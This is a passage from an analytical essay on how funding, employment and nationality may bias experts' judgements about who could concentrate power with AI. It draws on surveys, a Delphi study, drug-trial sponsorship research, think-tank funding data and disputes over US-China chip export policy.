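The public's answers show how much profession matters among people in the same country. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, the public rated the importance of managing US-China competition at 2.52, compared with 1.90 among researchers with American degrees. The US military was among the institutions the public trusted most with AI, at 1.56, while researchers working in the United States rated it 0.73. Both gaps are larger than the corresponding ones between researchers with American and Chinese degrees. The military question was worded differently for the public, who rated their confidence in the military to develop AI, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

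Trust in the government also varies by party. Pew found in August 2024 that 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. The parties barely differed on companies, at 60% and 59%. A Democrat was president at the time, so some people were presumably judging the administration rather than the government as an institution. If experts do the same, Pew's figures on their trust in the government may be out of date, because Pew finished surveying them before Donald Trump returned to office.

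### The 2026 Delphi study

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, including "power centralization". They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025.

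For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Their average probability of catastrophic harm from power centralization by 2030 was 18% (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) if organisations and governments carry on as they are, and 11% if they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Each expert also chose the three risks that most concerned them. Power centralization was among the choices of 23.5%, second to the category of weapons and cyberattacks.

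The 18% covers more than the chance that someone seizes power, because the category, "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", includes economic inequality. Catastrophe could mean global democratic collapse, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. One expert justified a rating by pointing out that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 share index had grown to 38% of its value, but an expert thinking of a military coup could have given the same rating.

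Saeri and colleagues list five of the experts' comments under this risk in their supplement and quote a sixth in the main text. Five of the six are about companies or AI developers becoming too rich or powerful, and one of these adds that a government might buy companies' data for surveillance. The other is about poor countries falling behind rich ones. None of the six mentions a coup or the Chinese Communist Party. The researchers chose the supplement's comments partly for being representative, so many of the experts may have had companies in mind, but six comments are weak evidence for that.

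The study's experts also rated developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, as highly or primarily responsible for nearly all the risks. "Responsible" here means responsible for addressing a risk. The experts gave a single rating that covered an actor's obligation to deal with the risk, its capability to do so, and how far it causes the harm. Only the last has much to do with who might seize power, so the ratings do not rank actors by how likely they are to concentrate power.

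The study can't show whether experts' employers affected their answers. Of the 227 experts who gave a type of employer, 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and 9 at frontier AI companies. The supplement lists these numbers but doesn't break down ratings by employer or region. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, but a breakdown would probably not help much. Experts rated the severity only of risks they claimed expertise in, and 80 of the 272 claimed expertise in power centralization. If frontier AI company employees did so at the same rate, about three of the nine rated its severity. Regions were also unevenly represented, with 17 experts from Asia among the 211 who gave a region.

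The Delphi method would also tend to hide differences between employers. Experts saw what everyone else had written before they gave their final ratings, so a lab employee and a professor who started far apart may have ended closer together. This is useful for finding a group's considered opinion, but a researcher studying how employers affect ratings would want the first-round ratings.

### What podcast guests disagree about

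Experts who trust different institutions might disagree about values or about what is likely to happen. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied this using statements about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman interview podcast from 2018 to 2026. They had AI models break each guest's argument into premises and sort the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments and had no reservations about 196.

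The models then paired optimists with pessimists about existential risk and identified the root of each disagreement, a difference that would remain if the others were settled. Of these roots, 40.1% were about causal claims, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about current facts and only 11.1% about value judgements.

One pair was Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI can't be controlled. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun argued, in part, that breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for any single actor to gain a lasting, decisive advantage. If he is right, most scenarios in which a company or state uses a lead in AI to seize power are much less likely.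 This belief is convenient for someone at a large technology company, but people can test it, for instance by measuring how long leading developers stay ahead.

If disagreements about power concentration are similar, better evidence could narrow them more easily than it could narrow differences in values. Authors may still be biased, since ambiguous forecasts leave plenty of room for an employer's influence. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why guests argue as they do. They took profession into account when they compared the length of optimists' and pessimists' arguments, but their main results don't separate lab employees from professors. Also, one interviewer chose the guests, and existential risk is a broader subject than who might seize power.

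### How the gaps could arise

Experts' choice of employer could by itself produce the whole gap Pew found between universities and companies. Suppose that 1,000 experts divide equally between the two, that 495 of them distrust companies, and that no job changes anyone's mind. If 300 of the 495 (about six in ten) and 200 of the other 505 (about four in ten) choose universities, then 60% of university experts and 39% of company experts will distrust companies, as Pew found.

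Sorting on that scale is plausible. When Zhang and colleagues asked researchers what they would do if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to. Many of them might not resign, but if even some did, the remaining staff would be more comfortable with military work than the original staff.

Employers' influence could explain these percentages, but so could inside knowledge, if company experts have seen careful work that academics haven't. Self-censorship is less likely here than in published rankings because Pew reports only group percentages, so an employee could admit to distrusting companies without their employer finding out.

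Selection is a weaker explanation for the differences by country. Most people take their first degree where they grew up, usually before they have thought much about who should control AI. Upbringing, schooling and the news they read are more plausible causes of the gap in trust in the Chinese government. The researchers with Chinese degrees were still unusual, because they had published at leading international conferences and most probably worked abroad. If people who leave China are more critical of its government than those who stay, a survey of researchers inside China might find an even larger gap, but it would be harder to tell whether their answers were sincere.

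A survey that explained the gap would still not show which group was right. The ratings could mean that Americans trust the Chinese government too little or that people who grew up in China trust it too much.

### Trust is only half of a ranking

To rank power concentrators, an expert has to judge both how likely each one is to gain unchecked power and how it would use that power. Zhang and colleagues asked only about the second, which can produce a different ranking from the two combined. In an invented example, an expert thinks Baidu has a 1% chance of gaining such power and a 90% chance of abusing it if it does, while OpenAI has a 10% chance of gaining it and a 30% chance of abusing it. The overall risk is then 0.9% from Baidu and 3% from OpenAI, so the expert should rank OpenAI as the greater danger despite trusting it far more.

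This could be why Forethought and the researchers surveyed in 2019 seem to disagree about AI labs. Forethought's argument depends heavily on what the head of a lab could do, while the researchers judged how well a lab would behave. A survey that measured rankings directly would ask for both probabilities for each candidate and record each expert's employer, funders and nationality. It would also need far more than nine people from frontier AI companies.

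## Studies of how funding affects research and policy analysis

Surveys can show that experts with different employers hold different opinions, but not whether an employer or funder changed anyone's work. Medicine offers better evidence, because different sponsors have funded many trials of the same drugs, and it is usually obvious which result each sponsor wants.

### Sponsored drug trials

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, a nonprofit network that reviews medical evidence, covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). For example, if half of the other studies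 found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored studies would.

The sponsored studies did as well as the others on randomising patients and following them up, and better on blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who is getting which treatment. Their conclusions were less likely to match their own results, but otherwise a reader using the standard quality checks would have found little wrong.

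A company can get a favourable result from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a poor alternative or with the wrong dose of a good one, or by measuring an outcome that is a poor indicator of patients' health. It can also leave disappointing trials unpublished. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) lists all of these as decisions that standard checks can miss.

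Companies may choose to fund trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work, which could explain part of the gap even if funding didn't influence the results. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. The drug company Wyeth was the only funder of 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with a competitor's, Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs Oostrom studied, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer had sponsored the trial.

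Most of this difference came from which trials were published. The effect of sponsorship shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, which makes a disappointing trial harder to hide. The published trials can therefore be misleading as a whole even if each one is honest. Think-tank analysts who avoid a subject because it would annoy a funder distort what readers see in the same way, but there is no register of the reports they decide not to write.

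### How a funder can shift a field without corrupting anyone

Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that a company can also bias a field by backing researchers who already favour it. Their example is a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test them. Bernard Lown of Harvard thought most patients with irregular heartbeats needed no treatment, and the researchers around him judged the drugs by whether patients died, which could take years to find out. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged the drugs by whether the irregular heartbeats stopped, which took days or weeks.

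Drug companies worked with the researchers Morganroth and Winkle, but cancelled Winkle's contracts when he found signs of deadly side effects and began to test the drugs more rigorously. Morganroth did not change his methods after the companies hired him. But researchers like him published a great deal with the companies' money, and their approach became standard even among cardiologists who had no industry funding. A large trial published in 1989 showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

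To check that selection alone could do this, they built a computer model in which money never changes what a researcher believes. It works like this:

1. Twenty researchers want to know whether to give patients a drug or leave them untreated. Leaving them untreated is better, with a success rate of 50% against 45% for the drug.
2. Each researcher has slightly different methods, which make each option look better or worse than it really is.
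3. In every round, researchers test whichever option they currently think is better, 50 to 100 times each. They share the results with colleagues, and everyone updates their beliefs by the rules of probability.
4. From time to time a researcher leaves and a newcomer copies the methods of someone in the field. The more tests a researcher runs, the more likely the newcomer is to copy them.
5. A company funds anyone whose methods make the drug appear to succeed more than 48% of the time. The money pays for extra tests, 20 per round in one version and 100 in another.

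Suppose 20 researchers each run 75 tests a round, and five of them use methods that suit the company. Without funding, a newcomer has about a 25% chance of learning those methods. If the company pays each of the five to run 100 extra tests, they run 875 of the field's 2,000 tests, and the chance rises to about 44%. The five also supply more of the evidence that everyone else sees.

In the simulations, the more the company paid, the fewer researchers ended up choosing the better option. If all researchers used the same methods, the money made no difference, because the company had no basis for choosing among them. Public funding could make things worse if the agency supported the most productive researchers, because it then gave more money to those whose productivity the company had already raised. The field did much better when the agency ignored company-funded work in choosing whom to support.

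Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto point out that no real company could know in advance how much each scientist's methods favor it. In their own model, the company had to learn this from results, and it could still push the field to the wrong conclusion. Awarding some grants at random worked well as a remedy in the model. They also doubt that a public agency could reliably tell whether industry had funded a given study.

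These simulations show that selection can bias a field even when everyone in it is honest, but they can't show how often this happens or how much it contributes to the gap that Lundh and colleagues found.

### Technology companies and academics

Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that technology companies select researchers in much the same way. One of their examples is a set of studies of the 2020 US election by academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook. The two academics in charge already had ties to Meta, and they could recruit only people who had taken part in an earlier project with the company. Every experiment also needed Meta's approval. The outside observer who oversaw the project called this "independence by permission".

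Researchers can also demand stronger evidence of harm than of benefit. In research on whether Facebook improves well-being, Meta counted a result as significant if its p-value was below 0.1. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if there is no real effect.) In the election project, leaving the platform appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, the p-value rose to 0.076, which the team counted as not significant. The correction is good practice, but under the threshold used in the well-being research, even the corrected result would have counted as evidence that Facebook changes votes. Someone ranking who is likely to concentrate power with AI could similarly ask for proof that their employer is dangerous while accepting a plausible story about a rival.

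Another tactic is to fund sound research on other causes of a problem. Tobacco companies promoted work linking lung cancer to asbestos, and Coca-Cola funded work linking obesity to lack of exercise. An AI lab could similarly fund good research on how foreign governments might misuse AI. The research might all be accurate, but readers would learn very little about labs from it.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues support their case mostly with examples, but they also give some figures on disclosure. They found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledge Meta's money, although the company's research blog names more than 1,000 people it has given grants or fellowships. This comparison is rough, because one grant may lead to several papers or none. Still, most academics publish more than one paper, so many of the recipients probably don't mention the funding.

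### What AI companies and universities study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares what companies and universities publish about AI safety. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, they identified 1,178 of these as work on safety and reliability. They also searched all the titles and abstracts for words connected with eight areas where AI products already in use could do harm.

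About 6% of the university papers and 4% of the company papers dealt with one of these areas. The table gives the number of papers on each area and, in brackets, their share of all generative AI papers from that group. Papers with authors from several institutions count as fractions.

| Area | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
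| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

These figures are weaker evidence of commercial bias than the overall gap suggests. About half of the gap comes from medicine, and several of the universities have medical schools. Companies wrote about their models' errors at twice the universities' rate, and about disclosure and auditing at roughly the same rate, although both subjects can embarrass them. They also devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability in general, compared with 12% for the universities.

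Misinformation fits the commercial explanation better, because universities wrote about it at nearly three times the companies' rate. By the end of the period, research on whether models treat groups of people unfairly came almost entirely from universities, while the companies focused on testing models and controlling their behaviour before release.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities partly to commercial incentives and partly to an ideology that stresses unlikely but catastrophic risks from future AI. If people who already held that view went to work at the labs, the difference in topics is at least partly due to selection. The study can't separate the two explanations. It also compares employers, not funders, so a professor with a Google grant counts only as an academic. All four researchers belong to the AI Disclosures Project and recommend that companies disclose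 more data, so they have a position of their own. They name the three foundations that funded the work.

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and colleagues used the acknowledgements in AI papers to identify who funded them. From 2018 to 2022, large technology companies funded about 10% of the papers at ten leading AI conferences. The median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers with no declared funding.

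Holman and Bruner's model predicts this if companies' money makes researchers more influential. But companies may instead fund people who are already doing influential work, and some of the most cited papers introduce widely used free tools. Funding type also explains only about 1.8% of the variance in citations. Gnewuch and colleagues put it at 13.3% because they read their correlation of 0.133 as the share of variance, but the correlation has to be squared first.

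The paper's title also mentions "greater insularity". Industry-funded papers did cite one another more than other papers cited them, but only by about 2 percentage points, and the tendency to cite similar papers was even stronger among those with public funding or none. Researchers seem to cite people in similar circumstances regardless of who funds them.

### Undisclosed interests in AI policy

Policy papers resemble rankings more than technical papers do, because their authors have to weigh risks against one another. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell found in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that five of the 17 had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not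 disclose. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and the other four had co-founded technology companies, including World Labs and Databricks. In October 2024 the 17 added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but they didn't specify which.

Casper and colleagues think that calls for more evidence often serve to delay regulation, as they did for tobacco and fossil fuels, so they were looking for faults in an article they disagreed with. By their own count, 12 of the article's 17 authors had no undisclosed company ties and signed the same text as the other five, so the case is little evidence either way on whether those five were biased. But a reader who wanted to take the authors' company ties into account could not have relied on the affiliations printed with the article.

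Gnewuch and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies.

### Think tanks and defence money

The best-known figures on defence funding come from the Quincy Institute's *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate* (2023). Quincy examined 33 leading American foreign-policy think tanks and identified donors for 27. Of these, 21 had received money from the Pentagon or its contractors, including all ten of the highest-ranked.

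According to Truthdig's *How the Military-Industrial Complex Sets Media Narratives on Ukraine*, the Quincy Institute counted how often The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal cited each think tank in articles published from March 2022 to January 2023 about US military involvement in Ukraine. Think tanks with defence funding received 85% of the citations, seven times as many as those that take no money from defence contractors.

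Much of that ratio reflects how many think tanks take defence money. The funded group had 21 think tanks and the unfunded group had six, so the funded group would have received 3.5 times as many citations even if journalists had cited every think tank equally often. Per think tank, the ratio is about two to one. Fame could explain the rest, because reporters call well-known institutions and contractors presumably prefer to give to them. The six without defence funding include Human Rights Watch and the libertarian Cato Institute, which reporters might consult less about weapons for reasons unrelated to money.

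Quincy also read the think tanks' publications on the war and found that those with defence funding gave more support to military responses. It called this a correlation and said it had not tried to establish causation. An analyst might favour arming Ukraine because Russia invaded it, and might have held that view long before joining a think tank. Brett Heinz, who co-wrote a critical report on one defence-funded think tank, told Quincy that censorship is hardly necessary if an institution hires only people who already agree. Citation counts can't distinguish this kind of selection in hiring from funders' influence on what analysts write.

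The Quincy Institute has since built a public database of think-tank funding. By March 2026 it covered 75 think tanks, which together received over $7 million from Pentagon contractors in 2024, according to the institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026). The Atlantic Council received the most ($2.53 million), followed by the Center for a New American Security ($1.42 million) and the Aspen Institute ($625,000). These figures are conservative estimates because about 40% of the think tanks disclose no donors.

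Seven million dollars is not a large sum for the whole sector, since the Brookings Institution alone had operating revenues of more than $94 million in one recent year. A small grant can still matter to the programme that depends on it, but these figures aren't evidence that contractors pay for most of what Washington's foreign-policy analysts write.

### Quincy's own funders

When Quincy launched the database, it wrote in *Big Ideas and Big Money* that none of the data implied causation. But in the 2026 announcement, it suggested that the funding "might explain" why so many think tanks supported the American war with Iran. It singled out three institutions that promoted the war and did not name their donors, although nobody can tell without those names whether contractors' money influenced their position.

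The Quincy Institute's donors know that they are paying for arguments for military restraint. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2024) states that 34% of its support came from foundations and 66% from individuals, and that it spent 365 days advocating ceasefires in Ukraine and Gaza. One of its researchers said in Capital Research Center's *A conversation with the Quincy Institute's Nick Cleveland-Stout* that it accepts no money from governments or Pentagon contractors. Some of its strongest support comes from the philanthropies of George Soros and Charles Koch, and a Quincy Institute donor list also includes the MacArthur and Ford foundations.

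By the standard Quincy applies to others, this is a clear correlation between funding and conclusions. A Quincy analyst who decided that the United States should send more weapons abroad would face much the same difficulty as an analyst at a contractor-funded think tank who decided that it should send fewer. One difference is that a foundation doesn't profit from a ceasefire the way an arms maker profits from a war. Soros and Koch also disagree about much else, so their support can't easily be explained by a shared commercial interest.

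Quincy's database covers only governments and contractors, so it leaves out the kinds of donor that fund Quincy. Quincy says it limited the database this way because it lacked the resources to track every kind of donor and because its mission is to expose the dangers of a militarised foreign policy. It is fairly open about its own funding, and it tells readers that it employs the people who gave it four stars out of five for transparency. The database's counts are as reliable as the donor lists behind them, which anyone can check. Quincy's position shows mainly in which donors it chose to count and how it explains its findings.

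### New America and Google

A dispute at New America, a Washington think tank, suggests what can happen when an analyst offends a funder, which counts of donations can't show. The New York Times reported in August 2017 that New America had received more than $21 million since 1999 from Google, its executive chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation. Schmidt, who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, had chaired New America's board until 2016.

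Open Markets, a team at New America, campaigned against monopolies. In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the team's leader, Barry Lynn, published a statement praising the decision. According to the Times, Schmidt told New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, that he was unhappy with the statement. Within days she wrote to Lynn that it was time for his team and New America to part ways.

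Lynn said his team had to leave because it criticised Google. Slaughter said the content of his work had nothing to do with the decision, and that he had repeatedly refused to meet the organisation's standards of openness and collegiality. Google said it had played no part in the decision.

The Times also quoted an email that Slaughter sent Lynn the previous year, before a conference critical of Google, warning him that he was endangering funding for his colleagues. New America's leadership was therefore considering Google's money when it dealt with the team's work. The email doesn't show that Google asked for anything, though Google wouldn't have needed to if Slaughter could guess what would upset it. Slaughter's complaint about collegiality may also have been sincere, since it is uncollegial to put colleagues' salaries at risk without warning them. In her favour, New America had employed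 Lynn for about 15 years.

Lynn and his team founded the Open Markets Institute and continued to criticise Google from there, but New America lost its most prominent critics of the company. A reader who compared New America's output before and after 2017 might conclude that its analysts had become friendlier to Google, even if none of those who stayed had changed their minds.

### How far the findings apply to rankings

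None of these studies measured whom authors name as likely to concentrate power with AI, or whether funding affects that choice. The drug trials come closest to showing that funding changes what readers see, but the size of that effect can't be applied to research on power concentration. Drug companies sell the products they test, while funders of research on power concentration rarely earn anything directly from the resulting ranking. Drug trials also have outcomes that researchers can count.

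Funding could affect rankings more than it affects medical research. Authors have much more freedom in a ranking than in a trial, and no large study will correct a mistaken ranking as the 1989 trial corrected the cardiologists. The effect could also be smaller, because funders of this work want different things. Arms makers, investors in AI labs and foundations that oppose corporate power all pay for analysis, and their effects may partly cancel out. But drug companies also compete with one another, and Oostrom still found a strong effect when comparing only trials with industry funding, so competition between funders does not eliminate the effect.

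Holman and Bruner's explanation probably applies to research on power concentration better than any of the numbers do. It requires researchers who use different methods, a field that rewards productive people, and funders who can choose which researchers to support. All three conditions seem to hold there, since authors disagree even about which question to ask and a few donors supply much of the money. An author who says that no funder interfered may well be telling the truth, but the field could still lean towards what its funders already believed.

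Researchers could test for funding bias directly by adapting Oostrom's method. They would collect many published comparisons of the same two candidates, such as the Chinese Communist Party and the heads of AI labs, and check whether their ranking depends on who funded the comparison. They would also need some record of what authors chose not to publish, because selective publication caused most of the bias in the drug trials. Think tanks could help by announcing the subject of each report when they commission it, so that outsiders would notice if the report never appeared.

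## Charges of hawkishness and naivety about China

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both rank the Chinese Communist Party first among those likely to concentrate power with AI, and both have business interests that benefit when Americans worry about China. Critics accuse authors like them of *hawkishness*, or overstating the threat from a rival state and so feeding an arms race. The opposite charge, *naivety about China*, is that the critics understate what the Chinese state would do with advanced AI. Both charges mix claims about motives, which are hard to check, with claims about China, which are somewhat easier to check.

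### Who gains from the idea of a race

The journalist Yi-Ling Liu makes the first charge most fully in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in Transformer. Liu argues that technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to promote export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. The article draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), an academic paper that Liu wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer.

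One of Liu's cases is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and Eric Schmidt chaired. Many of its members came from industry. In 2021 it warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers. After the commission closed that October, its leaders pursued the same aims at a new, privately funded organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project, according to the AI Now Institute.

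Scale AI is a more direct case because it sells to the Pentagon, including a $249 million deal it won in 2022. Its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, warned a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI. Then, in January 2025, the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, he ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale announced its contract for military planning less than two months later. The timing proves little, since the two sides had presumably been negotiating before the advertisement ran.

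OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 submission to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and cited it in support of every policy it proposed, including looser copyright limits on training data. In 2017, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told US intelligence officials that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up with China, which he said had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. One official later concluded that Altman had been making a sales pitch.

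Companies have also invoked China to avoid regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill on AI safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, captured by a press photographer, included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In a 2021 letter, twelve former senior defence officials made much the same case against new antitrust laws. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

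Executives have wanted lighter rules at home whether they thought China regulated too little or too much. Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese competitors who faced different rules. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, quotes the head of a small AI company who warned against copying China's regulations, which he said do serious harm. Both men could be right about different rules, but if opposite claims about China lead companies to the same conclusion, that conclusion probably doesn't depend much on China.

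According to Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's magazine, the investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulating AI start talking about beating the Chinese once he brings up China. This shows that he knows the argument about China is useful, but he may also believe it.

### Open Philanthropy, CSET and RAND

Critics make a similar charge against some funders of AI safety work. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded the RAND Corporation and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. It also funded fellowships that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies.

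In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Transformer cites WIRED reporting that traces the key work to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* goes further, saying the controls gave "every indication" that CSET had directed them. It blames effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of the money for AI safety.

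Paul Triolo adds a commercial connection in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025). Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so he backed both a think tank whose former staff designed the controls and a company whose Chinese competitors those controls hold back.

That looks bad, but the dates don't fit a commercial motive well. Anthropic had not released a product in October 2022, and ChatGPT came out a month later, so nobody was yet competing with Chinese chatbots for customers. Fear of what a hostile government would do with advanced AI explains the policy better, and it also explains why a foundation worried about global catastrophes would pay for the research. If so, funding and opinion were linked mainly because Open Philanthropy chose people who already shared its concerns.

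RAND is a weaker example than CSET. It receives large sums from the US government, so Open Philanthropy's grants are probably a small part of its income. An analyst there who wanted to please a funder would have more reason to please the Pentagon than Open Philanthropy.

CSET has also published work that plays down the race. *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* acknowledges that talk of an arms race often goes beyond the technological reality. But it also says that AI depends on data, algorithms and computing power, and that policymakers pay most of their attention to the first two. An analyst can think that Americans exaggerate China's progress and still want to keep chips from China, and has a good reason to if they think China is behind because it lacks chips. Such work is therefore evidence against the charge that CSET exaggerated China's abilities, but not against the charge that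 it favoured confrontation.

Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. Liu nevertheless names the foundation among those who appear to have shaped Biden's policy. That makes a self-serving motive less likely for this part of the article, although Liu treats the foundation much more gently than Andreessen Horowitz or OpenAI. A reader can't tell whether that is because of the funding or because the foundation wasn't asking for contracts.

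### The dispute over chip exports

The companies with the most money at stake disagree about China, so money doesn't simply make companies hawkish. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips, while Nvidia, which designs many of those chips, calls the controls "misguided". A trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also opposed stronger controls.

Executives disagreed about selling chips to China at a conference in September 2025. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) quotes Amodei as saying that selling advanced chips to China "is mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, accepted controls on the most advanced chips but wanted other countries to build their AI on American technology. The Trump administration already planned to let AMD and Nvidia sell some chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. It later allowed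 Nvidia to ship a more capable chip, the H200, under conditions.

This disagreement shows that not all companies benefit from hawkishness, but it doesn't show that any of them is unbiased. Nvidia and AMD gain from exports because they sell chips, while Anthropic gains from a ban because it buys chips and competes with Chinese labs. Each company takes the side that suits its business, as one would expect if interests affected opinions. Nvidia also uses the language of competition, arguing that America "wins" by sharing its technology, and the idea of a race with China can support almost any policy on chips.

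Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* suggests a way to test whether people who invoke China mean it. The essay estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power for AI as China, and that the safety laws its supporters want would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model, reducing the advantage to about 9.8 times. Exports matter far more. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, forecast that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if smuggling stopped, 10 times as much if it continued, and only about twice as much if Nvidia could sell China the chips then under discussion.

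Anyone who opposes safety laws for fear of China should therefore oppose chip sales much more strongly. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, opposed safety regulation but supported the sales. He argued that the United States is better off if Chinese AI runs on American chips than if China learns to make its own. The essay argues that China will learn to make them anyway. This is a real disagreement about strategy, so holding both positions is a reason for suspicion but not proof of bad faith. The essay also promotes a cause, since it presents AI safety advocates as the people who take China most seriously.

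Some hawkish views have less to do with business. Officials in the Biden White House told Axios that every decision about AI came back to staying ahead of China. Most of them had no chips to sell, though they may have absorbed this view from people with money at stake. Military money doesn't always produce hawkish work either. Austria's defence ministry cooperated on *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), an analysis whose subtitle calls the competition "the race that isn't one". But Austria is neutral and its ministry has little to gain from an American victory, so this example is better evidence about defence money in general than about the Pentagon's.

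In 2017, as Triolo points out, Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By 2025 he was among the best-known supporters of beating China. In between, he had founded a company that benefits from that policy. His change of view could reflect the company's influence, but it could also be a response to events. Chinese labs came much closer to the leading American ones during those years, and he may have concluded that a race was coming whether or not he supported it.

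### The charge of naivety

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the case for treating the CCP as the main threat. AI could free an authoritarian government from depending on human enforcers. Chinese security agencies have already used facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance to control ethnic minorities in Xinjiang. The Chinese military is also buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei writes, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me".

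Anthropic adds that the people in China who call export controls futile seem to be mainly officials and state media, who probably want to influence American policy. Executives at Chinese labs complain that they can't get enough chips. A reader could easily apply the point to Western critics who also call the controls futile, though Anthropic doesn't accuse any of them of repeating Beijing's line.

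Others have made the accusation openly. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel at the Capitol with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on AI regulation. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, responded that Chinese propaganda was trying to persuade Americans to stop building datacentres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) went further, suggesting that Beijing was working through Sanders.

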